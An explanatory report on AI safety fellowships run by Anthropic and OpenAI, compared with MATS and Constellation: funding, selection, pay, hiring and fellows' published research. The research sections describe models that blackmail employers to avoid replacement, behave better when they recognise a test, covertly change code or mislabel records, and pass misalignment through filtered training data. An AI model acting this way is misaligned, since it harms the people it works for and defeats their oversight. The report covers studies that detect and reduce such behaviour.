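# AI safety fellowships run by AI developers: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

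## What is a lab-run safety fellowship, and how does it differ from MATS?

AI safety research studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behaviour their makers did not intend. Much of it consists of experiments on large language models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists among its research areas scalable oversight (keeping models honest even when they are more capable than the people checking them), AI control (keeping models harmless in unfamiliar or hostile settings) and interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model). It also builds "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately make misbehave to study how misbehaviour arises.

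In a lab-run safety fellowship, an AI company pays outsiders to do safety research for a few months under the guidance of its staff. People in the field call companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind "labs". These three train many of the most capable models and employ their own safety researchers, and some of them also run fellowships. Nonprofits run independent fellowships, which are older. The largest is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars).

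A short placement can help a newcomer qualify for a safety job. Ryan Kidd, who leads MATS, said in January 2026 on The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that safety teams have money and vacancies, but are growing so fast that they want people who can soon supervise others. One manager on Anthropic's alignment team, he said, had 18 direct reports. To meet that standard, a newcomer needs a finished piece of research and a reference from somebody the employer trusts. A few months with a senior researcher can provide both, and a stipend (a living allowance) lets people do the work full-time. Kidd has an interest in this argument because he runs such a program, but Anthropic's hiring is consistent with it. The company reports that over 35% of its past fellows went on to join it full-time.

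### Four questions about who runs a fellowship

Even when a company is said to "run" a fellowship, different people or organizations may pay the fellows, choose their projects, mentor them, and recruit and house them.

In the Anthropic Fellows Program, for example, Anthropic pays for the stipends and computing. Its researchers pitch project ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it with a mentor. The mentors are mostly Anthropic staff, but Owain Evans of the nonprofit Truthful AI helped to mentor one of the program's best-known projects. Constellation, a nonprofit research center in Berkeley, manages the applications and interviews as what Anthropic calls its "official recruiting partner", and also runs the Berkeley workspace where fellows work.

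The Safety Fellowship that OpenAI (2026) announced in April divides the work in much the same way. OpenAI supplies the mentors and sets the priority areas. Fellows may work at Constellation or remotely, and questions about applications go to a constellation.org address.

A fellowship is lab-run if an AI developer funds it and provides the mentoring, even if another organisation sorts the applications. It would therefore be odd to call either program independent because of a recruiting contract and some office space. A program is independent if the organisation running it builds no frontier models, even if, as at MATS, many of its mentors work for companies that do.

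### MATS: independent money, shared mentors

MATS began as a pilot with about five participants, including Kidd. By August 2026, it counted more than 630 researchers who had taken part. MATS is a 501(c)(3) public charity, a US nonprofit that can receive tax-deductible donations, and it controls a sister company in London. Until 2024, it operated under the sponsorship of another charity, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative.

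MATS's accounts are the best evidence of its independence. Its *Financial Transparency* page lists about $20.9 million in cash donations for 2025, about 96% of it from two philanthropic funders, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and the Good Ventures Foundation. No AI developer appears among the cash donors. Developers have instead given access to their products. OpenAI gave access worth an estimated $120,000 in March 2026, Google gave $100,000 in credits in November 2025, and Anthropic gave $35,000 in credits in late 2024. These contributions are small compared with the cash donations, and MATS could manage without them more easily than it could without the labs' mentors.

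For its autumn 2026 cohort, MATS advertised mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as well as from nonprofits such as Redwood Research. The cohort ran for 10 weeks, from September 28 to December 4, mostly in Berkeley and London. Fellows received a stipend of $5,000 a month and $8,000 a month for computing, plus housing, meals and travel. This was the first autumn cohort, added as MATS moved from two cohorts a year to three. Summer cohorts are larger and last 12 weeks; MATS planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026. Kidd said about 75% of fellows continue into an extension, usually for another six months and sometimes for twelve. Fellows do not become employees, and according to Kidd their money comes as grants from a third party, while MATS provides the office, housing and community.

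The difference is less clear when it comes to who chooses the research. MATS selects mentors largely on ratings from a committee of 20 to 40 senior researchers and heads of organisations, and adds some picks of its own for variety. Each mentor or group of mentors then runs a "stream" with its own agenda. MATS's *Anthropic* page describes a stream in which eleven Anthropic researchers share a single application. The mentors pitch projects at the start, and fellows spend about a week trying them out. In the second week, each fellow gets a project, with the person who pitched it as main mentor. Anthropic's own program works in nearly the same way. Fellows in this stream work on an Anthropic idea under an Anthropic supervisor, but MATS is still independent because a charity organises it with philanthropic money.

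The money probably makes little difference to that fellow's daily work, but it matters more for the range of the program as a whole. MATS now has seven tracks, including policy and governance, biosecurity and founding new organisations, and a fellow there can work with people who have no tie to a developer. Anthropic asks its fellows for empirical projects in line with its own research priorities. It also says a good candidate would be interested in a full-time job at Anthropic, whereas MATS presents itself as a supplier to the whole field.

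### How MATS selects, and where its alumni go

Applicants to MATS first complete a general application, which includes written answers, a 20-minute reasoning test and the names of two referees. Those who advance in the empirical track take one or two standard assessments of technical skill and "research taste", the ability to tell a promising question from a poor one. They then apply to particular streams, where mentors may add their own interviews or tests. MATS matches applicants to streams using the mentors' rankings of applicants and the applicants' rankings of streams.

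*Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, an unsigned analysis that should be treated with some caution, gives figures for the summer 2026 round. About 2,200 people applied, about 600 reached the mentors, and about 120 (5 to 6%) received offers. A language model screened out the weakest applications and graded the rest against a rubric. Although the program is independent, Anthropic set its own take-home test as part of the selection. Among 87 applicants, the analysis found almost no relationship between rubric scores and test results (a correlation of 0.05). The rubric may still be useful, because only people who had scored well on it took the test, and a narrow range of scores can hide a real relationship.

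The offer rate is close to Kidd's figures for an earlier round, in which MATS accepted 4 or 5% of everyone who filled in the first form and about 7% of those who completed the next stage. Kidd thought Anthropic's program accepted about 2%, and attributed the gap to Anthropic's fame and MATS's larger number of places. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) repeats an estimate of about 1.6% for Anthropic and 3 to 10% for selective full-time programs in general.

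As of December 2026, MATS reported that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni worked in AI alignment, transparency and security. In an earlier announcement, after it had hosted 446 fellows, MATS reported that about 80% worked in AI safety and security and around 10% had co-founded startups in the field. The two figures cover different groups and describe the field differently, so the drop may not be real. Not everyone counted as working in the field had a job, as Kidd noted that some of the 80% were independent researchers living on grants.

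Neither figure gives the share of alumni who join AI developers. The 75% includes safety posts at both Anthropic and charities, while the other 25% presumably includes alumni who went to build more capable models, along with everybody who left the field. Other evidence only hints at how many alumni join developers. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, a 2024 survey, three alumni described themselves as working on AI capabilities (making systems more able). Two of them worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. According to the MATS page for the Anthropic stream, its fellows often find long-term homes at places such as Anthropic, Redwood Research and OpenAI. When MATS launched a longer residency for experienced researchers in 2026, it listed "MATS alumni temporarily unable to join a frontier lab" among the intended applicants, which suggests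 that joining a lab is a common ambition among alumni.

### Constellation's double role

Constellation is harder to classify because it is involved in both lab-run and independent fellowships. It describes itself as a nonprofit that aims to reduce catastrophic risks from AI by developing talent, supporting organisations and bringing people together. Its own program, the *Astra Fellowship*, runs in person in Berkeley for five months and pays $8,400 a month. Fellows who do empirical research also get roughly $15,000 a month for computing. Constellation says that over 80% of Astra's first cohort now work full-time in AI safety, some of them at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. One of the program's better-known products is *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress that two fellows began there with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo.

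By the definition above, Astra is independent. But according to a footnote on its page, three of its eleven empirical mentors (Joe Benton of Anthropic, and Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak of OpenAI) take part through their employers' own safety fellowships, which those companies run in collaboration with Constellation. Someone looking for an Astra mentor on the page may therefore be looking at an Anthropic or OpenAI fellowship. A single team at Constellation supports the fellows in all three programs. In spring 2026, applications for Astra and for OpenAI's fellowship both closed on May 3.

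So Constellation handles recruitment for two programs that might be expected to compete with its own. This isn't improper, and if the aim is to get capable people into safety research, it hardly matters to Constellation which program they join. But a nonprofit with close working ties to two developers then helps select people for both kinds of fellowship, and an applicant it misjudges may have fewer separate chances than the list of programs suggests. Programs that are independent of the labs can also have ties to other organizations. For example, 13 of the 34 strategy and governance mentors on Astra's page work at Coefficient Giving, the main funder of MATS.

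### Do the programs compete, or feed one another?

For applicants they plainly compete. yeedrag (2025), in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, documented applying to several safety fellowships in one season, and Kidd advises people to try other programs besides MATS. A forum post on how programs should turn people down, *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, includes a grid that sorts fellowships by how ready an applicant should be, with MATS, Anthropic's program, OpenAI's and Astra together at the most advanced stage. (Its author filled in the grid with the help of Claude and calls the placements "somewhat vibes based", so this is one person's impression, though a plausible one.)

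The labs pay more. Anthropic offered $3,850 a week, or about $16,700 a month, to the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, more than three times the MATS stipend for that autumn. MATS provides free housing and food, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it. For 12 weeks, MATS raised its stipend from $15,000 in summer 2026 to $19,200 for summer 2027, and its computing budget from $12,000 to $24,000. Competition from better-paid programs may have prompted the increases, but this is a guess. MATS can also arrange a visa, which Anthropic's program does not do, so the two programs don't compete for many foreign applicants.

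The same people often mentor in both kinds of program. Of the eleven mentors in the Anthropic stream at MATS, nine are also on the list of potential mentors for the Anthropic Fellows Program, and a tenth, Jack Lindsey, has mentored a fellows' project there. This kind of overlap goes back to at least 2023, when a discussion under *Apply to the Constellation Visiting Researcher Program* named four researchers who were mentoring in both Astra and MATS: Buck Shlegeris, Ethan Perez, Evan Hubinger and Owain Evans. The programs compete for mentors' time, since the hours a lab's researcher spends on the lab's own fellows are not available to MATS. Kidd called Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, probably the most important source of new research directions in the history of MATS, but said he would not be mentoring in the next program for lack of time.

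People also move between the programs, though the evidence is a handful of names and not a count. Fellows in the Anthropic stream at MATS often receive funding and further mentoring to finish their projects afterward, which makes the stream a natural route to further involvement with Anthropic. Kidd names Alex Cloud as a MATS mentor, and Anthropic lists Cloud first among the researchers on a project from its own fellowship, so someone senior enough to mentor fellows in one program could be a fellow in the other. Henry Sleight was an Astra fellow under Perez, then built up MATS's London program while working closely with its Anthropic mentors. He now works at Constellation, as does Aris Richardson, who manages research programs there and has also worked at MATS.

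## How does the Anthropic Fellows Program work, and how has it changed?

In the year before it announced the Fellows Program in late 2024, Anthropic completed about a dozen projects with outside researchers. Several of its staff had started as outside collaborators. The fellowship turned these loose arrangements into a program people could apply to, with a start date and a stipend.

### The 2025 pilot

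Anthropic planned a first cohort of 10 to 15 fellows, who would work full-time for six months from mid-March 2025. Each would receive $2,100 a week and access to benefits. The cohort would share a research budget of about $10,000 per fellow per month for computing, data produced by paid workers and other costs. Fellows would meet their mentors weekly and talk to them on Slack in between. Anthropic wanted every fellow to be first or joint first author of a safety paper by the end of the program.

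Fellows were not Anthropic employees. They worked from shared workspaces in the Bay Area or London and only visited the company's offices. All their projects had to use open-source models or public APIs (online services through which anyone can pay to use a model), so they couldn't study unreleased Claude models or examine the inner workings of released ones. This ruled out some safety research but made the experiments easier for others to repeat. It also presumably meant that Anthropic didn't have to share confidential information with newcomers.

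Anthropic said it started the pilot mainly because earlier collaborations had sped up its own safety work, even when the collaborators were new to the subject, and because it thought the field needed more researchers and a wider range of perspectives. It also knew of many engineers who wanted to move into safety but weren't sure how, so it aimed the pilot mainly at people in the middle of a technical career.

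The announcement named 14 possible mentors, about one per fellow. They included Ethan Perez, Evan Hubinger and the AI welfare researcher Kyle Fish, as well as Jan Leike and John Schulman, who had both joined from OpenAI that year. Nine of the 14 were still listed for the mid-2026 cohorts, and Anthropic had added others, such as the security researcher Nicholas Carlini.

### From application to finished project

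For the cohort starting in October 2025, Anthropic cut the initial term to about two months, with a possible four more "based on how well the collaboration is going". This let Anthropic drop a weak fellow early, but it also meant that people had to leave a job for a position that might end after two months. In 2026 Anthropic set the term at four months, again with a possible extension.

An applicant for the May or July 2026 cohort started on Constellation's website. After the application and a check of references came technical assessments and interviews, and then a research discussion. Anthropic described these stages only in outline, but it had given more detail for the October 2025 cohort:

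- a 90-minute coding test in Python, while Anthropic collected written feedback from the applicant's references
- a 55-minute coding interview that involved no machine learning
- a 15-minute conversation about research ideas with a team lead from Alignment Science, the Anthropic group behind the program
- a take-home research project, with five hours to do it and a 30-minute review afterwards.

That adds up to a little over eight hours, more than half of it on the take-home project. The tests suit a program for good engineers who may never have done research. Anthropic says it cares much more about the ability to carry out research than about credentials. Applicants need to be fluent in Python, but they don't need a PhD, publications or machine learning experience.

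Fellows must have permission to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, and must live in that country during the program. Anthropic sponsors visas for its regular staff but not for fellows. A foreign researcher whom Anthropic would hire may therefore be unable to join the program, which is the usual first step towards a job at the company.

Successful applicants then choose among the pitched projects, which have already been screened. According to Anthropic's advertisement for a program lead, from the time of the two-month format, the lead collects proposals from researchers, asks for feedback on them, helps pick the best, and matches fellows to projects and mentors by skill and interest. Fellows have a real say in how a project develops, but less in the choice of topic.

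Fellows then spend 40 hours a week on the project for four months, and should produce something public, usually a paper. The pilot required fellows to use outside infrastructure for everything. Anthropic has since loosened this rule slightly, and fellows in 2026 "primarily" use outside infrastructure.

For the pilot, Anthropic wanted people who were keen to continue in empirical safety research after the fellowship. By August 2025, it also wanted them to be interested in working full-time at Anthropic.

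### What a fellow costs

The table gives the terms for US fellows and the approximate cost of one fellow who spends the whole budget.

| Cohort | Length | Weekly stipend | Research budget per month | Cost per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 6 months | $2,100 | $10,000 | $115,000 |
| October 2025 | 2 months, with up to 4 more | $2,100 | $15,000 | $49,000 to $145,000 |
| May and July 2026 | 4 months | $3,850 | $15,000 | $125,000 |

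In the pilot, each fellow's stipend came to $54,600 over 26 weeks, with another $60,000 for research. Under the 2026 terms, the stipend comes to about $65,000 over 17 weeks, with the same amount for research. Anthropic therefore spends slightly more on each fellow than it did in the pilot, although the fellowship is about a third shorter.

More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. At $115,000 to $125,000 each, the program would have cost $23 million to $25 million so far. This estimate is too high if many fellows left budget unspent, stopped after two months in the October 2025 cohort, or have yet to finish. It also leaves out extensions, benefits, office space, Constellation's work and the time of Anthropic's researchers, which may well be the largest expense. Over nearly two years, Anthropic has probably spent about as much on its fellows as MATS received in cash donations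 in 2025 alone.

For January 2027, Anthropic raised the stipend again in at least one part of the program, the economics and policy workstream. Fellows there will get $4,615 a week, or about $78,000 over 17 weeks. The increase is 20% for Americans and about 50% for fellows in Britain and Canada, whose earlier stipends (£2,310 and C$4,300 a week) were worth about a fifth less than the American one. Anthropic may not have given its safety fellows the same raise. The economics and policy fellows will have a workspace in San Francisco, whereas earlier cohorts had workspaces in Berkeley and London. The program's length, work permit rule and lack of visa sponsorship are unchanged.

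### Growth into five workstreams

At the start of 2026, the program was still meant for safety research, and Anthropic ran a companion program in security. In a later posting, after applications for the May cohort had closed, Anthropic advertised the safety fellowship in much the same terms. But by the time it was recruiting for the cohort starting on July 20, with a deadline of April 26, it had divided the program into workstreams and dropped the word "safety" from the program's stated purpose. The program had been "designed to accelerate AI safety research and foster research talent", and its purpose was now "to foster AI research and engineering talent".

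According to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a notice for students at the University of Southern California's engineering school, there are five tracks:

- AI safety
- AI security
- machine learning systems and performance
- reinforcement learning
- the Anthropic Institute Fellows, who work on economics and policy.

The third and fourth tracks include capabilities research. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote of fellows on "capabilities-focused projects", so at least some fellows work on making its models more capable. Work on systems and performance generally means making models faster or cheaper to train and run. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results, and developers rely on it to make models better at tasks such as coding. Both kinds of work can also serve safety. For instance, someone might use reinforcement learning to study how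 models learn to cheat on their tasks.

Once fellows arrive, Constellation supports those working on safety and security, while Anthropic directly supports those on capabilities projects. In June, everyone still applied through the same portal, though Anthropic was working to separate the applications.

Anthropic also admits fellows more often. It ran the program twice a year in 2025. In 2026 it planned cohorts for May and July, and *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026) reported that another would start in late September or October. The next cohort begins in January 2027. The program now also reaches people earlier in their careers. USC Viterbi recommended it to students about to graduate, while the pilot drew mid-career engineers.

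The title "Anthropic fellow" is therefore less informative than it was in 2025. On its main program page, Anthropic still describes the program as one for AI safety research and lists only safety, security and model welfare topics. It reports a total of more than 200 fellows but doesn't break that down by workstream. Most of them probably worked on safety or security, because the other workstreams are new, but that assumption will become weaker with each cohort.

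### How many fellows Anthropic hires

Anthropic has published several figures for how many fellows it hires, and they are easy to confuse because they count different things.

Over 40% of fellows in the first cohort joined Anthropic full-time, according to an earlier version of its program page. That is the highest figure for fellows who took jobs, but it means only about five to seven people if the cohort was as small as planned. In its posting for the May and July 2026 cohorts, Anthropic gave the same percentage for fellows in "previous cohorts" who had received a full-time offer. Both statements can be true only if nearly everyone who received an offer accepted it or the figures are imprecise.

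In June 2026 Anthropic replaced the single number with a range, saying that 25 to 50% of fellows in previous cohorts had received an offer. That range is consistent with the later figure of over 35% who joined. Fellows need an offer to join, so if some cohort had an offer rate of only 25%, others must have had rates high enough to bring the overall rate above 35%.

The proportion of fellows hired has therefore fallen slightly, while the number has grown a great deal. Even if only half of the 200 fellows had finished by the autumn, 35% would mean 35 new employees, compared with a handful from the pilot. The program matters to Anthropic's recruitment. In an advertisement for a program lead, the company credited the fellowship and "similar programs" with a majority of the Alignment Science team's recent papers and new hires. Anthropic had a reason to make the job sound important, and the similar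 programs may include MATS, but the claim is plausible given the other numbers.

Anthropic spent roughly $350,000 on stipends and research funding for every fellow it hired, including the money spent on fellows it didn't hire. In return, it also got the fellows' research and could watch candidates work for four months before making an offer, which reveals more than an interview. The hiring rate is a poor guide to how much the fellowship improves someone's chances of a job at Anthropic, because the company picks fellows partly for their interest in working there, and some are good enough that it might have hired them anyway.

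### Two better-paid offshoots

In autumn 2026 Anthropic opened two programs for people with more experience than a typical fellow. Both pay much better.

The Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship is for researchers in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy and law. It runs from January 12 to May 8, 2027, and pays $100,000 to $167,000 for the four months. According to Anthropic's job posting, *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, applicants must have or be finishing a PhD in one of these fields, or have equivalent research experience, and must already have permission to work in the United States. Like the fellows of October 2025, these fellows are formally employed by another company.

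Conceptual fellows get access to Anthropic's internal tools for testing models, which are mostly unavailable in the main program because it relies on outside infrastructure. They test how well Claude reasons in their field and work to improve its reasoning. A philosopher might write hard cases in ethics, and an economist might write modelling problems with known answers. Fellows turn this material into evaluations, which measure a model's performance, and reinforcement learning environments, which are sets of tasks and scoring rules that developers can use to train the model.

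Anthropic argues that the program is needed because many important questions, including some in AI safety, have no single checkable answer, so models need expert judgment to handle them well. This could help safety research, where it is often hard to tell a good argument from a merely persuasive one. But it would also make Claude more useful to law firms and economic consultancies. The fellowship is closer to capabilities research than to the 2025 pilot, though it may also benefit safety.

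The timing probably limited who could apply. Crawford (2026), in *Conceptual Research Fellowships at Anthropic*, shared the call with fellow law professors on October 16, twelve days before the deadline. Anthropic planned to make offers by November 20, less than eight weeks before the program's start. Few professors can drop a spring term's teaching on such short notice, so the program probably suits people who are on leave or just finishing a doctorate. An economist might also compare it with the economics and policy workstream, which starts in the same month and lasts as long but pays at least a fifth less.

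The Anthropic Residency is for senior technical people who want to move into AI, such as professors in quantitative subjects, founders of technical companies and experienced engineers. They don't need a background in machine learning. Residents work on problems that Anthropic's researchers outline, with a mentor, a computing budget and time set aside for study. Placements last six weeks, three months or six months, paid at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year. A six-month resident would earn $175,000 to $250,000, at least three times what a pilot fellow received for the same period. Applications closed on November 22, 2026.

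Anthropic had used the name before, in *Resident*, an older job posting that offered 6- to 12-month positions to people from other fields who wanted to become machine learning researchers. The new version openly builds on the Fellows Program. Anthropic justifies it by saying that as models improve, research depends more on deciding which questions are worth asking, and that senior people are often already good at this. But the Fellows Program selects heavily for the ability to get research done, which models are taking over. If Anthropic is right, in a few years a newcomer who codes well will be less useful to it than one with good judgment, and it will have to change its coding tests.

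Like the larger program, the Residency mixes safety with other work. Jobmeerkat's *Anthropic Research Resident* (2026), a summary of the British job posting, describes a route into empirical safety research, but the teams that take residents include machine learning systems and reinforcement learning. Residents will also need the same scarce mentors as fellows. Sara Price, Ethan Perez, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks are possible mentors for the Residency, and all have been on Anthropic's lists of mentors for fellows.

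## What have Anthropic's fellows published, and is it safety research?

In January 2026, Anthropic wrote that over 80% of fellows in its previous cohorts had produced papers. It later attributed the figure to one early cohort. Rumage, writing for Built In, identifies that cohort as the first, which was planned for 10 to 15 people. By autumn 2026, Anthropic was reporting that over 65% of more than 200 fellows, or at least 130 people, had published work from their fellowship.

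The lower figure doesn't show that later fellows did worse, because the 200 include people who were still working, such as the cohort that began in July 2026. If 80% of fellows eventually publish, but none before they finish, about 40 unfinished fellowships would lower the overall rate to 65%. The two figures may also count different things, since "published work" could include a blog post or a piece of software. Fellows on the newer capabilities workstreams may be less free to publish, though this is a guess.

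Both rates count people, and fellows often share a paper. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele et al., 2025) lists six authors from the program. If all six belonged to the first cohort, as the date suggests, roughly half of that cohort co-wrote this one paper.

### Subliminal learning

One of the program's best-known findings is that a language model can pass on a preference through data that never mention it. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and their coauthors reported this in July 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Samuel Marks of Anthropic and Owain Evans of Truthful AI were among the mentors, and Brodsky, in *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other*, also lists UC Berkeley among the institutions involved. The basic experiment has five steps:

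1. Researchers give a model a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls. This model is the "teacher".
2. They ask the teacher to do something unrelated, such as continuing a list of numbers.
3. They filter the answers to remove any reference to the trait.
4. They fine-tune (train further) a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining answers. This copy is the "student".
5. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

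In *Subliminal Learning*, Willison (2025) describes a teacher model that is given the numbers 693, 738 and 556 and continues the list with 347 and 982. The student, a GPT-4.1 model, names the dolphin as its favourite animal before training on such lists and the owl afterwards. The change can go beyond a single word. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a student with a cat-loving teacher answers "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

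Subliminal learning transmits misalignment (a tendency to act against the developer's intentions) as well as harmless traits such as a love of owls. Code and written-out reasoning can carry a trait, as numbers can. Developers often train models on text from other models and filter that text for bad content. Even if a filter removed everything objectionable, the student model could still pick up the teacher's faults.

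According to Anthropic, the effect occurs only when teacher and student share a base model, the version of a model from which developers train later ones. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) makes the weaker claim that researchers see the effect most consistently when both come from the same model. The risk is therefore much greater when a company trains a model on output from a closely related model than on output from an unrelated one.

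The theoretical explanation assumes that the teacher is the base model with its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) changed by a small amount *d*. On any set of prompts, the teacher's outputs then differ from the base model's by about *Jd*, where the matrix *J* describes how outputs change with the parameters. The student starts from the same base model and takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. This step moves its parameters in the direction *JᵀJd*. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is *d·JᵀJd* = |*Jd*|², which cannot be negative.

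So imitation never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. If the teacher got its trait from one small training step, then to a first approximation the student's step will also improve its score on the teacher's training objective, or at worst leave it unchanged. A student with a different base model has a different *J*, so the guarantee no longer holds. The argument covers only tiny steps, while real fine-tuning takes many, so it shows why the effect is possible but not how strong it will be.

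Other researchers have since studied how this transfer works. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that Schrodi and colleagues found it depends on a few positions in the text where teachers with different traits would have written different things. Hiding those positions from the student mostly stops the transfer. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) treats the teacher's instruction as a "steering vector", a fixed shift in the model's internal activity that the student learns to reproduce. Its experiments used two small open models, 10,000 training examples per student and 50 test questions.

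Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Many of the experiments on open models use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters alone. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that LoRA produces the effect. It cannot determine whether this is true of the OpenAI models in the original study, which showed the effect reliably, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) follows seven traits through successive generations of models and reports that they usually fade or hold steady, which offers some reassurance about faults building up over time.

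### Models that blackmail their employers

In the agentic misalignment study, fellows tested whether a model working as an agent (carrying out tasks by itself) would harm its employer to protect itself or its goals. They placed 16 leading models from several developers in simulated companies, where the models could read sensitive information and send emails without approval. In a typical scenario, company emails revealed that the model was about to be replaced, and the model could prevent this by acting unethically. Models from across the industry sometimes did so, and some resorted to blackmail.

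The scenarios were fictional, and the models' output sometimes identified them as tests. The blogger thezvi reports in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment* that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of the cases where its output stated that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it stated that the situation was a test. If identifying a test makes a model behave better, tests will understate the danger. But this is only a correlation, and the more contrived runs may have differed in other ways. The post also mentions an experiment by Wyatt Walls, which suggested that the self-preservation depended on one line in the models' instructions. The study is better evidence that models can act this way than of how often they would do so at a real company.

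It did change how Anthropic trains Claude. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces the behaviour mainly to Claude 4's safety training, which used ordinary chats and included almost no examples of using tools as an agent. The team first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant refusing to misbehave in similar scenarios, which reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advised users on ethical dilemmas, worked just as well and did better on a broader test of misbehaviour. Minh Le, the fellow from the subliminal learning study, co-wrote the paper.

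In July 2026, Aengus Lynch, who led the original study, published a follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026). He did this work as a fellow, with two coauthors from Anthropic, one from MATS and one from the UK's AI Security Institute. The paper describes newer models that covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud, mislabelled records or coached people to disclose confidential information. Lynch and his coauthors warn against ranking models by these results, because they deliberately searched for failures, adapted the scenarios to particular models and ran each scenario only 20 times per model.

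### Tools for examining models

Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, mentored by Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey, released open-source tools that draw "attribution graphs", maps of the internal steps a model takes to reach a particular output. Each point on a graph stands for a feature, a pattern of activity that often corresponds to a recognisable idea, and the links show how features influence one another. For example, a model asked which river runs through the capital of France might activate a feature for Paris before answering "the Seine". A researcher who sees this on the graph can alter the Paris feature and check whether the answer changes.

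The project's main result is software, so it has no single main figure to report. Researchers can use the software to trace and annotate circuits (groups of features that work together) in supported models and test their own explanations. But the graphs show only part of what a model does, and outsiders can't use the software on Claude because Anthropic doesn't release Claude's parameters.

Petri, another open-source tool on Anthropic's list of fellows' work, uses AI agents to put other models through simulated situations and look for bad behaviour. Lynch and colleagues used it for their 2026 study. In a security project, Winnie Xiao and Cole Killian, mentored by Nicholas Carlini and Alwin Peng, had AI agents look for flaws in smart contracts (programs that hold and move money on a blockchain). In simulation, the agents found exploits worth $4.6 million and two previously unknown flaws.

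### Teaching a model the reasons for its rules

Some developers write a document that sets out how their models should behave, then fine-tune the models on examples of good behaviour. But the same examples can fit several different principles. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) adds an earlier stage that trains the model on many artificial documents discussing the rules and the reasons behind them. Chloe Li and Nevan Wichers were fellows, and their three coauthors (Sara Price, Samuel Marks and Jon Kutasov) work at Anthropic.

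To test the idea, they first trained two copies of a small model in the same way to prefer some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. One copy had already been trained on documents that explained these preferences as valuing affordability, and the other on documents that explained them as a liking for American things. After the cheese training, the first copy favoured cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

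They then ran a more serious test using agentic misalignment scenarios. Training the models on documents about the rules and then fine-tuning them cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in the open model Qwen2.5-32B, and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B, also an open model. Fine-tuning on examples with written-out reasoning, without the documents, left the rates at 48% and 14%. Neither the documents nor the fine-tuning worked nearly as well alone.

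The advantage may not last in models that get far more training. With enough examples of reasoning, the comparison method caught up on Qwen3-32B, and both methods brought misconduct close to zero. Li and colleagues acknowledge they need harder tests to tell the methods apart.

They also compared ways of writing the rules. Models that had learned only the rules sometimes reinterpreted them to justify doing harm. Explaining the reasons for the rules cut the rate from 20% to 2% in Qwen2.5-32B, while adding more detailed rules cut it to 12%. Developers had mostly argued about such choices on philosophical grounds, so even a small experiment is useful. Google DeepMind has since adapted the method for its Gemini 3 Flash model, which suggests that it is useful outside Anthropic too.

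### The dispute over six projects

In August 2025, AI safety researchers argued online about whether the program deserved to be called a safety fellowship. A critic warned applicants that two of the six papers from the previous round were not primarily about safety, and advised them to make sure they wouldn't end up on such a project.

One of the two was *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, which shows that reasoning models can do worse when they think for longer. Gema and colleagues added irrelevant puzzles or code to simple questions, such as how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange. With longer reasoning, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on the version with puzzles fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%. DeepSeek R1's fell from 70% to 30% in the worst case. The paper's section on safety reports that Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more self-preservation when it reasoned for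 longer. The critic thought this section was too small to make the paper safety research.

The other paper, *Unsupervised Elicitation*, presents a way to train a model without human labels. The algorithm labels examples itself and looks for a set of labels that fit together well. The researchers used it to help train an assistant from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and this assistant outperformed a version trained with human supervision. The critic considered this one of the research topics that most improve AI capabilities. The paper's supporters replied that the method also made models more truthful and harmless, and that people will need such methods to supervise models more able than themselves. The critic answered that the truthfulness test mainly checks knowledge of common misconceptions, and that the harmlessness test consists almost entirely of innocuous requests. Consistency is also a poor guide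 to good values, because bad values can be consistent too.

A defender was willing to accept that one of the six projects was not safety research and that another served both safety and capabilities. The defender argued that research often changes direction and that fellows who find something interesting should be able to publish it. The defender also argued that the world spends far more on capabilities than on safety, so a little spillover into capabilities does limited harm. By this count, at least four of the six projects were aimed at safety, and arguably the equivalent of five and a quarter.

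*Inverse Scaling* is easier to defend as safety research than it first appears. Its five main tasks measure ability, but Gema and colleagues also ran 15 safety-related tasks, so the paper's main focus depends on whether one counts the tasks or the pages spent on them. A developer could use the results to improve its models, but the paper mostly documents failures and doesn't provide a method for fixing them.

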